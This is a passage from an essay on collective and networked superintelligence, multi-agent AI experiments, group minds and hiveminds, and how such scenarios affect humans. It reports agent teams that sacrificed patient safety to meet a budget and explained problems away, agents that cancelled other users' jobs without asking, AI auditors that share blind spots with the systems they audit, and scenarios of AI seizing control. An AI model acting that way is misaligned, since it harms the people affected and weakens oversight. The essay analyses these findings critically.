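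Tomašev and colleagues make a mainly economic case that a network of models could become generally intelligent. The best model is too expensive for most tasks, so customers buy cheaper specialists, and somebody builds a system that sends each task to the right one. Such a network could become generally intelligent without anyone noticing, since there is no single model to test. They suggest watching for groups of models that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone.

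Part of this argument is already out of date. In December 2025, it rested partly on the fact that most models could complete only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. Ten months later, OpenAI's agents were completing some longer research tasks by themselves. As single agents gain the abilities they lack, a network becomes less likely to reach general intelligence first. The economic point still holds, but only where a cheaper specialist saves enough to justify the work of coordinating it.

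In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) call the picture of one self-improving mind "almost certainly wrong". They argue that every earlier leap in intelligence created a larger social unit and did not depend on better individual brains. Language let knowledge build up over generations. Writing and bureaucracy let a Sumerian scribe keep grain accounts for a system he didn't understand. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents, and compare its growth to a city's.

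This account of history is reasonable, but our ancestors couldn't enlarge their brains, so they could only organise themselves better. AI companies can both enlarge their models and organise them better, and training larger models has produced much of the progress so far.

Evans and colleagues also look inside single models. They report that the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B simulate debates between different points of view as they work through a problem, although their developers had not trained them to do this. Strengthening these debates made the models more accurate, which supports the claim that good reasoning involves disagreement. It also suggests that a single machine can have some of the benefits of a society. In 1998, Vinge had imagined a similar superhuman with an enormously complicated inner society, in which the agent that made the final decisions might be hardly deeper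 than a person.

### When are many minds better than one?

Suppose ten agents independently attempt a problem, each with a 0.2 probability of solving it. All ten fail with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, so at least one succeeds with probability of about 0.89.

The group still has to recognise the right answer. If it picks one of the ten at random, it is right with probability 0.2, the same as a single agent. If it has a checker that accepts every correct answer and a tenth of the wrong ones, and it picks at random from the accepted answers, it is right with probability 0.69. If the checker accepts half of the wrong ones, the probability falls to 0.33.

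The gain also shrinks if the agents fail on the same problems. Suppose a shared blind spot keeps every agent from solving half of all problems, and each agent solves the other half with probability 0.4. Each agent's overall success rate is still 0.2. But even with a perfect checker, the group's probability of success falls from 0.89 to 0.50, and adding agents can't raise it above half.

The need to communicate also limits a group of agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and ten thousand form about 50 million, so in a large group most members can't talk to most others. When two agents do talk, each has to fit what it has learned into a message, and some of it gets lost.

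Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured how these benefits and drawbacks balance. They compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every arrangement had the same tools and instructions and a matched computing budget, so a team couldn't do better just by doing more work. The table shows the single agents' success rates and the percentage by which the teams' rates were higher or lower.

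| Task | Single agent's success rate | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −39% |

On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The table supports this only roughly, because single agents did about equally badly at financial analysis, web searches and command-line tasks, but teams helped a lot only with financial analysis.

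Whether the work can be divided seems to matter more. One agent can study a company's filings while another reads the news. But to make a wall in Minecraft, an agent has to look up the recipe, move the stone and then craft the wall. Teams used up their budget on messages because they assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see.

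In the same study, teams with no communication or checking failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. The study also reports that these teams amplify errors 17 times, but that figure is an estimate of wasted work based on the agents' logs.

The teams had at most four agents, and the models date from 2025. The matched budget also removes one of the main reasons for having a society. A company with a thousand times more computing power can't always make one agent think a thousand times faster, but it can run a thousand agents.

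### Ten thousand agents and one theorem

In September 2026 OpenAI ran about ten thousand agents on a question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years nobody had known whether, according to these equations, a smoothly moving fluid could reach infinite speed in a finite time. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the agents proved that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

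Staff divided the agents into groups whose members could message each other. Some groups tried to prove that the fluid always stays smooth, and others tried to prove the opposite. When about 100 agents solved a related problem, the Euler equations for frictionless fluids, staff moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution. Staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used another AI system to share each group's best ideas with the others. The proof came 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

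The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). If all ten thousand had worked the whole time, one agent writing at the same speed would have needed about a century to write as much. They sent 2.7 million messages, one for every 48,000 tokens, so they spent far more effort working than talking.

This is the best evidence so far that a large population of AIs can do superhuman intellectual work. It is weaker evidence for the society model, because OpenAI didn't report a comparison with fewer agents. The agents also ran on a new AI model that was much more capable than any the company had released, so nobody can tell how much of the success came from how the agents were organised and how much from their individual ability. Staff did some of the coordination, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the agents' strategy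 to earlier work by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

Mathematics also suits such a society unusually well. Agents can try thousands of approaches at once, only one has to work, and Lean checks proofs almost perfectly. People still have to confirm that the statement Lean checked is the one they wanted to prove, but that is much easier than checking the proof. There is no comparable way to check a business strategy or a foreign policy.

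### Institutions and the pace of change

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan build partly on this difference in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They see a widening gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. They accept that AI will be transformative, expect it to keep improving fast, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they argue that how fast its effects arrive will depend mainly on how fast people and organisations change, so they want governments and other institutions to start reforming now. Their view is close to More's Surge, with institutions in the role he gave to money and partners.

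This argument is strong for hospitals, courts and schools, where somebody has to approve each change and answer for mistakes, but weaker where a new organisation can replace an old one. A company staffed almost entirely by agents wouldn't have to persuade its employees to work differently, and its rivals would have to respond. Institutions also slow the use of AI more than its development, so a laboratory could contain a superhuman society years before hospitals changed how they work.

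Falling costs weaken another of More's brakes, the small number of superintelligences. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. Quanta reports that the Navier–Stokes run cost several million dollars. If the trend lasted ten years, the same run would cost a few dollars, and anyone could afford to run a society of ten thousand agents for an afternoon.

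### Who is responsible for the whole?

A society of minds can be capable without being careful. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked AI agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The test group had 28 cases among 100 patients. Treating 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, and nobody else would have cost $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

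Single agents mostly protected the patients, while teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, more often protected the budget. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. So a test of a single agent, or even of a team on another task, is a poor guide to what a team will do.

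Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer had one part of the program to write, so often nobody ran the whole program on real data. Agents that did see the program sending sick patients home were more likely to explain the problem away or leave it to someone else. Differences in testing the program, noticing problems and fixing them accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task. On the news task, they explained part of the gap for only one model.

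Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to make one programmer responsible for overall safety, with permission to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. This brought most teams close to the single agents' level. Division of labour depends on agents keeping to their own jobs, so a society of agents also needs someone responsible for whatever the other jobs don't cover.

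Those teams at least had common goals. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that serve different people and share something scarce. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent, and the agents shared an overnight computing budget too small for everyone's jobs. With Claude Opus 5, agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, while a single agent serving all the researchers achieved 64%.

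Larger teams did worse partly because many agents never acted. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents running on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models often cancelled or cut back other people's jobs without asking.

Small changes to the rules often made a large difference. In another setting, agents had to find urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic and rebook the patients they displaced. Clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for an ordinary single coordinator. In a third setting, agents often placed a group order before reading messages they had already received. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 attempts, 73% succeeded if the order was blocked until the agent had read its messages, compared with 46% without that change.

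In most of these experiments, a society did well when someone had designed its rules. These results support Evans and colleagues' argument that people should put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. They also count against the hope that order will emerge from a crowd of capable agents, as it was supposed to in Chislenko's market.

### Do many copies make one agent?

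If one company runs a million copies of one model, "society" may be the wrong word for them. The copies have the same training, so they may want much the same things and have little to bargain over. Genewein and colleagues point out that a coordinating AI could talk to every member directly, without the layers of managers that a human organization needs. The company can also redirect or replace all the copies at once, as OpenAI did when it moved agents between problems and switched them to a newer version of the model partway through. To a rival, such a group would look like a single agent. Bostrom's argument that the first superintelligence could determine the future would then apply to the group as much as to a single program.

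The experiments complicate this, because agents that act alike are not necessarily coordinating. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes agents running on the same model that all received the same warning about other drivers. They reacted in the same way, even when their past experiences differed, and the whole group did worse as a result. A single planner would have spread them across the roads.

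In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), each of nine agents chose between a service that could take six jobs and one that could take two. Groups completed more jobs when each agent received a different random number than when all nine received the same number. The numbers contained no information about the services, but the agents could use them to make different choices.

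Identical agents can therefore make the same mistakes without following a common plan. Srinivasan's teams had a similar problem. Nine copies of one model behaved worse than one copy alone, even though they had the same goals. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much, if anything, a group of identical models can gain from teamwork, because human groups gain a lot from having members with different skills.

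But a random number or a safety lead is an easy remedy. Companies have good reason to make their agents work together well, so the agents probably won't stay this clumsy at it. A very large group of copies could then act almost as a single agent, whatever its inner life is like.

This matters most to anyone who relies on AIs to keep each other in check. Evans and colleagues want government AIs to audit the AIs of companies and of other branches of government. They compare these roles to those of judge and attorney, which work whoever fills them. That is true of courts only because the judge and the attorney are different people. If the auditor and the AI it audits are copies of one model, both may have the same blind spot, in which case the auditor will approve the other's mistake. Brin's proposal for rival AIs that expose each other has the same weakness. The number of independently trained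 models, and of separate owners who control them, would therefore be a better measure of how well a society of AIs can police itself than the number of agents.

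## When is a group one mind, and do its members remain persons?

A million copies of one AI model might act almost like a single agent, but that wouldn't settle whether they were a single mind. The word "mind" covers three things a group might have: ability, meaning that it solves problems; agency, meaning that it holds fairly stable beliefs and goals and acts on them; and consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be the group, beyond what it is like to be each member. Advocates of collective minds usually have good evidence of ability, and then write as if agency and consciousness followed from it.

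A group can have ability without agency. The average of a crowd's guesses at the weight of an ox often beats almost every individual guess, but the crowd has no goals. A village chess club could have agency with hardly any ability if it kept the same aims for decades but lost every match.

In *What is it like to be a group agent?* (2015), the philosopher Christian List calls something an agent if it represents how the world is, represents how it would like the world to be, and can act on both. A well-organised firm or court can qualify, but the shoppers who happen to be in a supermarket don't. Two people carrying a piano downstairs act together on a shared plan, but their individual beliefs and wishes explain everything they do, so there is no need to treat the pair as a third agent.

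Agency doesn't imply consciousness either. List defines agency so broadly that he admits a thermostat might just qualify. He also separates awareness from experience. In his sense, the FBI is aware of a fact if it explicitly holds the fact to be true and can retrieve and report it, none of which requires it to feel anything. A university can even have a kind of sleep without feeling anything. During holidays its offices close, its email servers send automatic replies, and it responds only to emergencies.

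### How a group can disagree with most of its members

An agent needs beliefs that fit together, and a group can't reliably get these by voting. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2004) gives the example of three judges who must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract, which requires both that there was a valid contract and that the defendant broke it.

| | P: valid contract | Q: breach | P and Q: liable |
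|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Although each judge is consistent, a court that follows the majority in every column contradicts itself, because it holds that P is true, Q is true and "P and Q" is false. To avoid the contradiction, the court has to depart from the majority somewhere. It can find the defendant liable, which two of the three judges think is wrong, or clear the defendant and reject a premise that two of the three accept.

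Changing the voting rule doesn't remove the problem. List and Pettit proved that no procedure can always produce complete and consistent judgments while meeting three conditions: it accepts any combination of consistent individual opinions, it gives every member equal weight, and it decides every proposition by the same rule, looking only at the votes on that proposition. A group that wants to be consistent has to give up one of these conditions. Many would give up the last by voting on the premises and deducing the conclusion.

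Voting on each criterion separately can produce a decision that nobody supports. Futility Closet's *The Discursive Dilemma* (2016) describes three employees voting on a pay sacrifice that should go ahead only if it meets several criteria. If there are three criteria and each employee rejects a different one, every criterion passes by two votes to one, although all three employees oppose the sacrifice.

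This is a good reason to treat group agents as real, since their beliefs can't always match what most members believe. It also means that a consistent planetary mind would sometimes hold views that most people reject, even if it hadn't absorbed anyone.

But members can undermine the procedure. Suppose Judge 2 knows that the court will deduce its verdict from P and Q. She thinks the defendant should win, so she votes against P as well, although she believes it. P now fails by two votes to one, and she gets her verdict. If members often vote like this, the group's "beliefs" depend on who votes most strategically, and the group could stop being much of an agent even though its membership hasn't changed.

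### Is the United States conscious?

Materialists think people are conscious because of how their matter is organised. In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, Schwitzgebel (2014) argues that materialists should take the same view of some countries.

Schwitzgebel starts with two imaginary aliens. A "supersquid" has its brain spread over a thousand detachable limbs, which communicate by light signals while they roam the sea. An "anthead" looks like a woolly mammoth, but has ten million insects in its head and hump in place of neurons. Both talk, make friends and enjoy art much as we do. He thinks it would be prejudice to deny that they are conscious. If he is right, a conscious being can have gaps between its parts, and its parts can be animals.

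Most materialists also think rabbits are conscious, so a conscious being needn't be clever. The United States responds to threats, feeds itself, counts its members through the Census Bureau and negotiates with other countries. Schwitzgebel thinks it does all this at least as intelligently as a small mammal. He also estimates that its members have about as many connections with each other as the neurons in a brain do. A brain has 10¹¹ neurons with about 10³ connections each, for a total of 10¹⁴ connections. The country has about 3 × 10⁸ people, each with about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells per eye. If one in 300 of those cells is carrying information from other people, the country also has about 10¹⁴ connections.

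The match is less impressive than it looks, because he counts light from surroundings that people have shaped as information passing between them. By that measure, you receive information from a decorator whenever you look at a painted wall. His evidence from behaviour is better, but the philosopher David Chalmers suggested an objection to him, without endorsing it. Single neurons can do very little, so a brain's intelligence must come from how they interact, whereas most of a country's intelligence is already present in its citizens. If two clever people sat inside a mammoth's hump and steered it by talking to each other, few of us would think the mammoth itself had a mind.

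Schwitzgebel's conclusion is conditional, so a reader may instead use it as an argument against materialism, or against his generous version of it. His argument also supports a planetary mind less than a national one, because he suggests that the United States acts as a unit more than humanity as a whole does.

### The exclusion rule

Under integrated information theory (IIT), the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's theory of consciousness, a country and its citizens could not both be conscious. The theory holds that the higher a system's φ, the quantity Engel and Malone borrowed to study groups, the more conscious the system is. To find φ, roughly, you look for the way of cutting the system in two that makes the least difference to how it behaves. If even this cut makes a large difference, φ is high.

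Nearly any two things that interact have some φ together, so the theory includes an exclusion rule to avoid implying that conscious beings are everywhere. When systems overlap, only the one with the highest φ is conscious. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, give an example with five small systems that interact weakly. Each has a φ of 0.19 and the whole has a φ of 0.03, so there are five tiny experiences and no sixth. They likewise say that two people in conversation do not form an additional conscious being, and neither do the 300 million citizens of the United States, because each part's effects should count only once and counting them again for the larger system would add nothing.

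*Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018) explains that early versions of the theory allowed conscious systems to overlap, and that version 3.0 introduced the exclusion rule, which bans this. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) keeps the rule.

If the rule is true, conscious people can't be parts of a conscious planet, so Brin's two-level mind can't exist in its literal form. A weaker form could exist, because the rule forbids only overlap. A conscious being could exist in the channels under the Earth's mantle and listen to everyone on the surface, as long as people's brains were not among its parts. It would then learn about people's quarrels, but they would not be its own thoughts.

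The rule also makes absorption physically possible. If the links between people became so strong that the group's φ exceeded each member's, the members would stop being conscious and the group would start. In *Is Consciousness Everywhere?*, Koch compares this to assimilation by the Borg. In a passage from his book quoted by GeekWire, he imagines engineers connecting two brains more and more closely until both people vanish and an "über-mind" appears. The theory sets no limit on this process. *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* (2026) proves that a system can satisfy all of IIT's requirements, including exclusion, with as much integrated information as you like.

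#### Should anyone believe it?

Schwitzgebel replies that the rule has absurd results. If an election had so many interlocking questions that the electorate's φ approached that of a single brain, one more postal ballot would at some point push it higher than a brain's. Every voter would then lose consciousness at once while continuing to walk, talk and insist that nothing had changed. Tononi and Koch could answer, probably correctly, that no real election comes near this, but the objection is that such a small change should never have such a large effect. *Exclusion and Underdetermined Qualia* raises a different problem: even if each experience has definite limits, it isn't clear that only one of several overlapping physical systems can be conscious.

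Some evidence supports the rest of the theory. When researchers send a magnetic pulse into an awake person's brain, the cortex responds with a widespread, complicated pattern of activity. In deep sleep or under anaesthetic, the response stays local or becomes uniform. This suggests that integration matters to consciousness, but it doesn't test the exclusion rule, because a theory without the rule could predict the same results.

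The theory as a whole is very contested. More than 100 academics have called it pseudoscience, and *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?* (IIT-Concerned, Klincewicz and Cheng, 2025) argues that its core claims can't be tested even in principle. Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) examine the charge critically and look for lessons in the dispute. An experiment with about 250 participants compared predictions of IIT with those of global workspace theory, and some of each theory's predictions failed (University of Birmingham, *Landmark study puts leading theories of consciousness to the test*).

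Global workspace theory, which Heylighen applied to the web, would allow a group to be conscious. List points out that the group would only need a shared workspace of the right kind. Theories that tie consciousness to representing one's own mental states would also allow it, since an organisation can keep track of what it believes. Neither kind of theory requires the members to lose their own consciousness. A theory that ties consciousness to living brains would rule out consciousness in the group but not in its members.

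List himself doubts that groups are conscious, for reasons that don't depend on the exclusion rule. If half of a board of directors were replaced with people who voted at random, the others would notice, adapt and carry on. The halves of a board therefore don't depend on each other very much, so its φ must be low. *What it might be like to be a group agent* replies that groups could in principle be integrated enough, though their experiences would probably be very unlike ours. Both could be right, since List is talking about organisations that exist now.

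### How wide is the link?

Members of existing groups communicate mainly through language, and speech carries about 39 bits of information a second. The two halves of a brain communicate through the corpus callosum, a bundle of some 200 million fibres. If each fibre carried one bit a second, the corpus callosum would carry about five million times as much information as speech. Fibres can probably carry more than that, so the real ratio may be much larger.

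Adding more people doesn't close the gap. If all eight billion of us were listening to somebody, we would together receive about 312 billion bits a second, some 1,500 times what the callosum carries on the same assumption. But each person would still receive only 39 bits a second, vastly less than the neurons in that person's head exchange. Humanity is loosely connected because of this difference, despite its large total bandwidth. Schwitzgebel's count of 10¹⁴ connections is a total, so it doesn't measure this difference.

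Video is faster, but he assumes one megabit a second for internet video, which is still 200 times less than the callosum on the same assumption. The viewer also can't send anything comparable back. Brain implants don't help yet because they are slower than speech.

These figures aren't strictly comparable. The figure for speech measures how much a listener couldn't have predicted, while one bit per fibre is a guess about raw signals. A single word can also remind a listener of a whole afternoon, because the listener already has the memory. A high data rate may not be enough either, since two computers copying files can exceed any of these rates without becoming a mind. So we can't use the comparison to work out how many bits a second would turn two people into one, though it does suggest that talking, writing and messaging won't merge them by accident.

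### One brain divided, two brains joined

Some people have lived with a much wider or narrower link than usual. Surgeons have cut the corpus callosum, which connects the two halves of the brain, in patients with severe epilepsy to stop seizures spreading between them. These patients seem like one person in everyday life, but researchers can show a picture to only one half of the brain. If the right half sees a spoon, the patient typically claims to have seen nothing, because the left half usually controls speech. Yet the patient's left hand can pick a spoon out of a pile of objects.

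Tononi and Koch take this as evidence of two separate minds, one of which can't speak. They predict that if someone gradually weakened the callosum, one experience would suddenly become two when the φ of the whole brain fell below the φ of each half. Nobody has observed this sudden change, and surgeons don't cut the fibres one at a time while questioning the patient.

Other researchers doubt that there are two minds at all. The psychologist Yair Pinto and colleagues reported in 2017 that two patients could indicate whether and where something had appeared on either side, equally well in words or with either hand. But the patients couldn't compare a picture on one side with one on the other. Pinto and colleagues concluded that perception had divided but consciousness hadn't. There are few such patients, they had epilepsy before the operation, and the halves of their brains remain connected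 through deeper structures and share a body. The evidence shows that cutting a wide link can separate some abilities and not others, but it doesn't show how many subjects of experience are left.

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, twins born in Canada in 2006, are the reverse case. They are joined at the head, and a bridge of neurons connects their thalami, relay stations deep in the brain. According to *HemiHive, in Hiding*, a 2018 blog post by the novelist Peter Watts, each can see through the other's eyes and feel what the other feels, and they share control of some limbs. They describe communicating silently as "talking in our heads".

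They also seem to be two people. One likes ketchup and the other doesn't, and each speaks of "my sister". Watts never heard them say "we" in the television footage, although each sometimes said "I" when referring to the other. If these reports are accurate, two people can share a good deal of experience without becoming one, and the boundary between them may be partly unclear even to them.

But the evidence is thin. Watts relied on documentaries and magazine profiles, and found almost no published science. The best-known test of the twins' shared vision was unpublished, and in 2013 one of their neurologists said it had not yet been shown whether they shared thoughts as well as sensations. Their bridge is also narrower than a corpus callosum and lies among the sensory pathways, so it may not carry what matters most for merging. And the twins grew up with it, whereas two adults who connected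 their brains at forty would each have decades of separate memories, which might keep their minds distinct or make the connection unbearable.

### Vinge's selves that merge and divide

In the 1996 essay attached to his replies, Vinge assumes that the number of minds can change. He starts with bacteria, which pass genes directly to one another, even between very different kinds. A strain that loses a contest may still contribute genes to later solutions, so he compares the whole kingdom to a library of four billion years of answers. Corporations, unlike bacteria, can grow and shrink. When one fails, its knowledge usually passes to others and very few people die.

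Vinge then imagines a worldwide system with billions of reasoning nodes, many of them superhuman. A node has a recognisable identity only while its link to the rest is narrow. Nodes join up to work on extremely hard problems, and later break down into "smaller souls", perhaps of merely human size, for jobs that need mobility. Losers in a competition go on participating. He found this world frightening because it would undermine the idea of a persistent self, but didn't think it had to be cruel.

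His comparisons show that knowledge can survive a merger, but not that a person can. Employees survive the merger of two firms because they were never identical with the firms. If the nodes are people, the people themselves are merged. And if a large mind later breaks into a hundred smaller ones, there may be no fact about which of them, if any, is a particular woman who joined it. The problem resembles that of copying one person, except that her memories now belong equally to everyone who joined with her.

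In 1998 Vinge imagined a superhuman with a vast inner society. This kind of mind threatens the self less, because the society would be unconscious and only the human-sized part at the top would be self-aware. We are already a bit like this, since most of what our brains do never reaches awareness. Such a creature would seem much like a person with extraordinarily good intuition.

In this picture, ability is separate from consciousness, so a mind could solve problems far beyond us while its experience remained about as rich as ours. The picture also favors the conscious self at the top over whatever lies below. Nobody would be lost if the society below were software with no experiences. But if it were made of people, they would be "unconscious" only from the top's point of view, and their lives could still go well or badly.

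### Would joining a hivemind be a loss?

The philosophers John Danaher and Steve Petersen think most people are mistaken to find hiveminds horrible. Their paper *In Defence of the Hivemind Society* argues that technology makes hiveminds plausible enough to take seriously, that we should be open to changes in what people value, and that a hivemind might be a good way for conscious beings to live. On this view, individualism could turn out to be one stage in the history of values.

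Merging into a group mind is attractive because much human misery comes from loneliness and from failing to understand each other. *Transparent Minds in Science Fiction* (Matthews, 2023) discusses Theodore Sturgeon's *More Than Human* (1953), in which characters with very different gifts combine into one being. One of them remembers a moment of contact with no language to stumble over and no ideas to misunderstand.

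A common objection is that persons are separate, so a benefit to one doesn't make up for harm to another. Danaher and Petersen could reply that this stops applying once nobody is separate, but it still applies to the people deciding whether to join. If joining ends their lives as persons, the benefits go to somebody else. A person might reasonably choose this, as parents make sacrifices for children who will outlive them, but it would be wrong to choose it for anyone else.

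A hivemind would also lose things that need more than one person. Friendship and love need people who can surprise each other, and independent judgement lets one person catch another's mistake. Matthews adds that people already tend to align their moods and opinions, mostly within groups they identify with, and that this could reduce the variety an effective hivemind would need. A society of many small, voluntary hiveminds would keep more of these goods than one that included everybody.

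Asking the members can't settle the matter either. In Adrian Tchaikovsky's *Children of Ruin*, an alien parasite speaks through an infected explorer and announces a wonderful new purpose. Her crewmate suspects that it makes its hosts believe whatever suits it. A happy hivemind member's testimony would be open to the same suspicion. Someone who had left would be a better witness. In Brian Aldiss's *Hothouse*, a character loses the intelligent fungus that had been steering him. He feels lonely and limited, but free, and can see both what it gave him and what it took.

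### What members would need in order to survive

Members of a group that has only ability, or ability and agency, remain separate conscious beings. Such a group may treat them terribly, but that danger and its remedies are political. Once links run directly between brains, the members' survival as separate beings depends on how people build and use those links.

Each brain would have to stay much more tightly connected within itself than to the others. According to IIT, this keeps the members conscious. On other theories it is still a sensible precaution, because it keeps each person's memories and character from merging with everyone else's. A member would also need to tell her own thoughts from those that came from other members, which the Hogan twins apparently manage most of the time. Without this ability, a person might still have experiences but no longer have a view of her own from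 which to agree or disagree with the others.

She would also need some privacy. In Dan Morgan's novel *The Several Minds*, which Matthews also describes, telepaths learn to put up a screen that keeps others out. Something similar would let members form their own views before hearing everyone else's. They would also have to be able to act on their own conclusions in their own lives, though they wouldn't need to win every vote, since no consistent group can always follow its majority. Teilhard's principle that "union differentiates" could hold among people like this.

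The ability to leave is the condition most likely to fail. A right to disconnect means little if a member has kept half of her memories in other people's heads for thirty years, or has let the group make all her decisions. She might come out alive and conscious but no longer able to function as a distinct person. So members would have to disconnect regularly from the beginning, for long enough to find out whether they could still manage alone. If some of them couldn't, the group would have to slow down or stop.

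## What does each model predict for humans?

The right to leave a hivemind matters because people might dislike the result, and the same problem arises in other models. The table lists answers to four questions about each model, including whether people could undo the outcome. Answers marked with a dagger (†) are inferred from the rest of the model, and the others come from its advocates.

| Model | Do individuals persist? | Who holds power? | Who misses out? | Can people reverse it? |
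|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teilhard's Omega Point | Yes, and they become more distinct | Omega, which attracts people without forcing them | Anyone who refuses Omega, in the divided ending | No |
| Tipler's Omega Point | Yes, and the dead return as simulations | The machines that run the simulations† | Nobody, if the machines resurrect everyone | No† |
| Brin's planetary mind | Yes | The planetary mind on some matters, governments on the rest | Nobody, since even its opponents live under its rules | No |
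| Global brain (Heylighen) | Yes, with more freedom and diversity | The whole network, with no centre | Countries that cut themselves off | Only with difficulty, once everybody depends on it† |
| Single machine (Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares) | Only if its goals protect them | The machine, following whatever goals it has | Everyone whose values it doesn't share† | No |
| Enhanced people (Kurzweil, Hanson) | Yes, if the change is gradual enough | Whoever owns the copies and equipment† | People who refuse enhancement or can't afford it† | Perhaps for one person, but not for an economy that relies on it† |
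| Society of minds (Chislenko) | Yes† | Many agents that coordinate without coercion | People with nothing to trade† | Yes, while people can still change the rules† |

Seven of the ten daggers are in the last two columns. Advocates have said much more about whether people survive than about who misses out or how anyone could undo the result.

An outcome can be irreversible even if nobody dies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts a loss of human influence as permanent only if people have lost every realistic means of regaining it. Brin's planetary mind meets that test because people can always complain about it but can't remove it. Chislenko's society doesn't meet it as long as human courts and governments can still shut down parts of it.

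The first three models predict that people will unite with something greater, while the global brain and society of minds models predict a partnership. The enhancement model predicts that people will become the greater minds themselves. All of these models give people a place in the new order, but people may also end up outside it.

### Dominant and limited AI

In his 1998 comment on Vinge, the physicist Michael Nielsen questioned whether greater minds would want to run the world. He called an AI *dominant* if it seizes control of every area that people care about controlling. He thought it far from certain that a superintelligent AI would be dominant, noting that Richard Feynman never ran for president. A *limited* AI would occupy some niche that people don't seriously compete for, and much of human life would go on as before.

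Nielsen compared this to our relationship with bacteria. Humans and bacteria both have a good claim to be the dominant species on Earth, depending on what "dominant" means. People also use some microbes, such as the fungus that produces penicillin, and Nielsen thought we might use a limited AI similarly.

Vinge found this plausible. He added that people might mistake such a mind for a force of nature. The best minds might prefer to live elsewhere, such as on the surface of a neutron star, where they could process data faster. But he worried that "second and third rate superhumans" might still be stuck here with us.

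The comparison with bacteria is too comforting, because bacteria are tiny, breed fast and would be almost impossible to wipe out. Humans need farmland, fresh water and energy, so we are more like wolves, which lost much of their territory when people wanted the land. Computers need land and energy too, so a limited AI would probably leave us alone only if it could easily get these elsewhere or had some reason to respect our claim to them.

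### Would the new minds need us?

The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford expected most of humanity to take no part in a singularity. He argued that a "simple resistive term" can make any singularity finite, much as friction limits a real machine's speed. In practice, he meant that nothing works perfectly and power supplies fail. A small group might still advance out of sight, but most people would barely notice. The group would have to protect its necessities from "outraged humanity", and it would have to deal with everybody else to have any physical power.

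Vinge replied that the new minds would plausibly soon have their own infrastructure. People would then lose the protection Benford was relying on, because the minds would no longer have to bargain with human engineers once machines could keep the power stations running. Independence would also remove one motive for coercion, since the minds would have no use for human labour. But people would then depend on the minds' goodwill, or on being out of their way.

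### An Earth reserved for humans

The roboticist Hans Moravec wanted laws to keep the new minds from interfering with humans. In his 1993 essay *The Age of Robots*, he expects robots to take over all work. Governments will tax the robot companies to pay for pensions, and the retirement age will gradually fall to birth. In *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he told Dike Blair that he had free-market reflexes but saw no alternative to redistribution. He thought poorer countries could also live on such taxes, though some might need international rules to protect them.

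Only humans can vote in Moravec's scenario. Engineers build the law into the companies' motives, so a company has no desire to cheat. Companies must act together against any outlaw, and those that grow too large must split up.

In Moravec's model, people on Earth are allowed to improve their health and intelligence within broad human limits. Anyone who wants to go further must give up legal status as a human, including the vote, the pension and the right to live on Earth. In return, they get enough money to set up a home in space. Moravec suggests that voters might let someone leave behind a copy, altered to prefer staying.

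In Moravec's scenario, most people are left alone, but some enhance themselves and leave the Earth. There they compete with one another and with former companies. Moravec calls these former humans and companies "Exes". They redesign themselves as they like, and stronger neighbours are likely to absorb any that fall behind, reusing their matter and useful thoughts. Moravec thinks this may happen routinely to people who wait too long before leaving.

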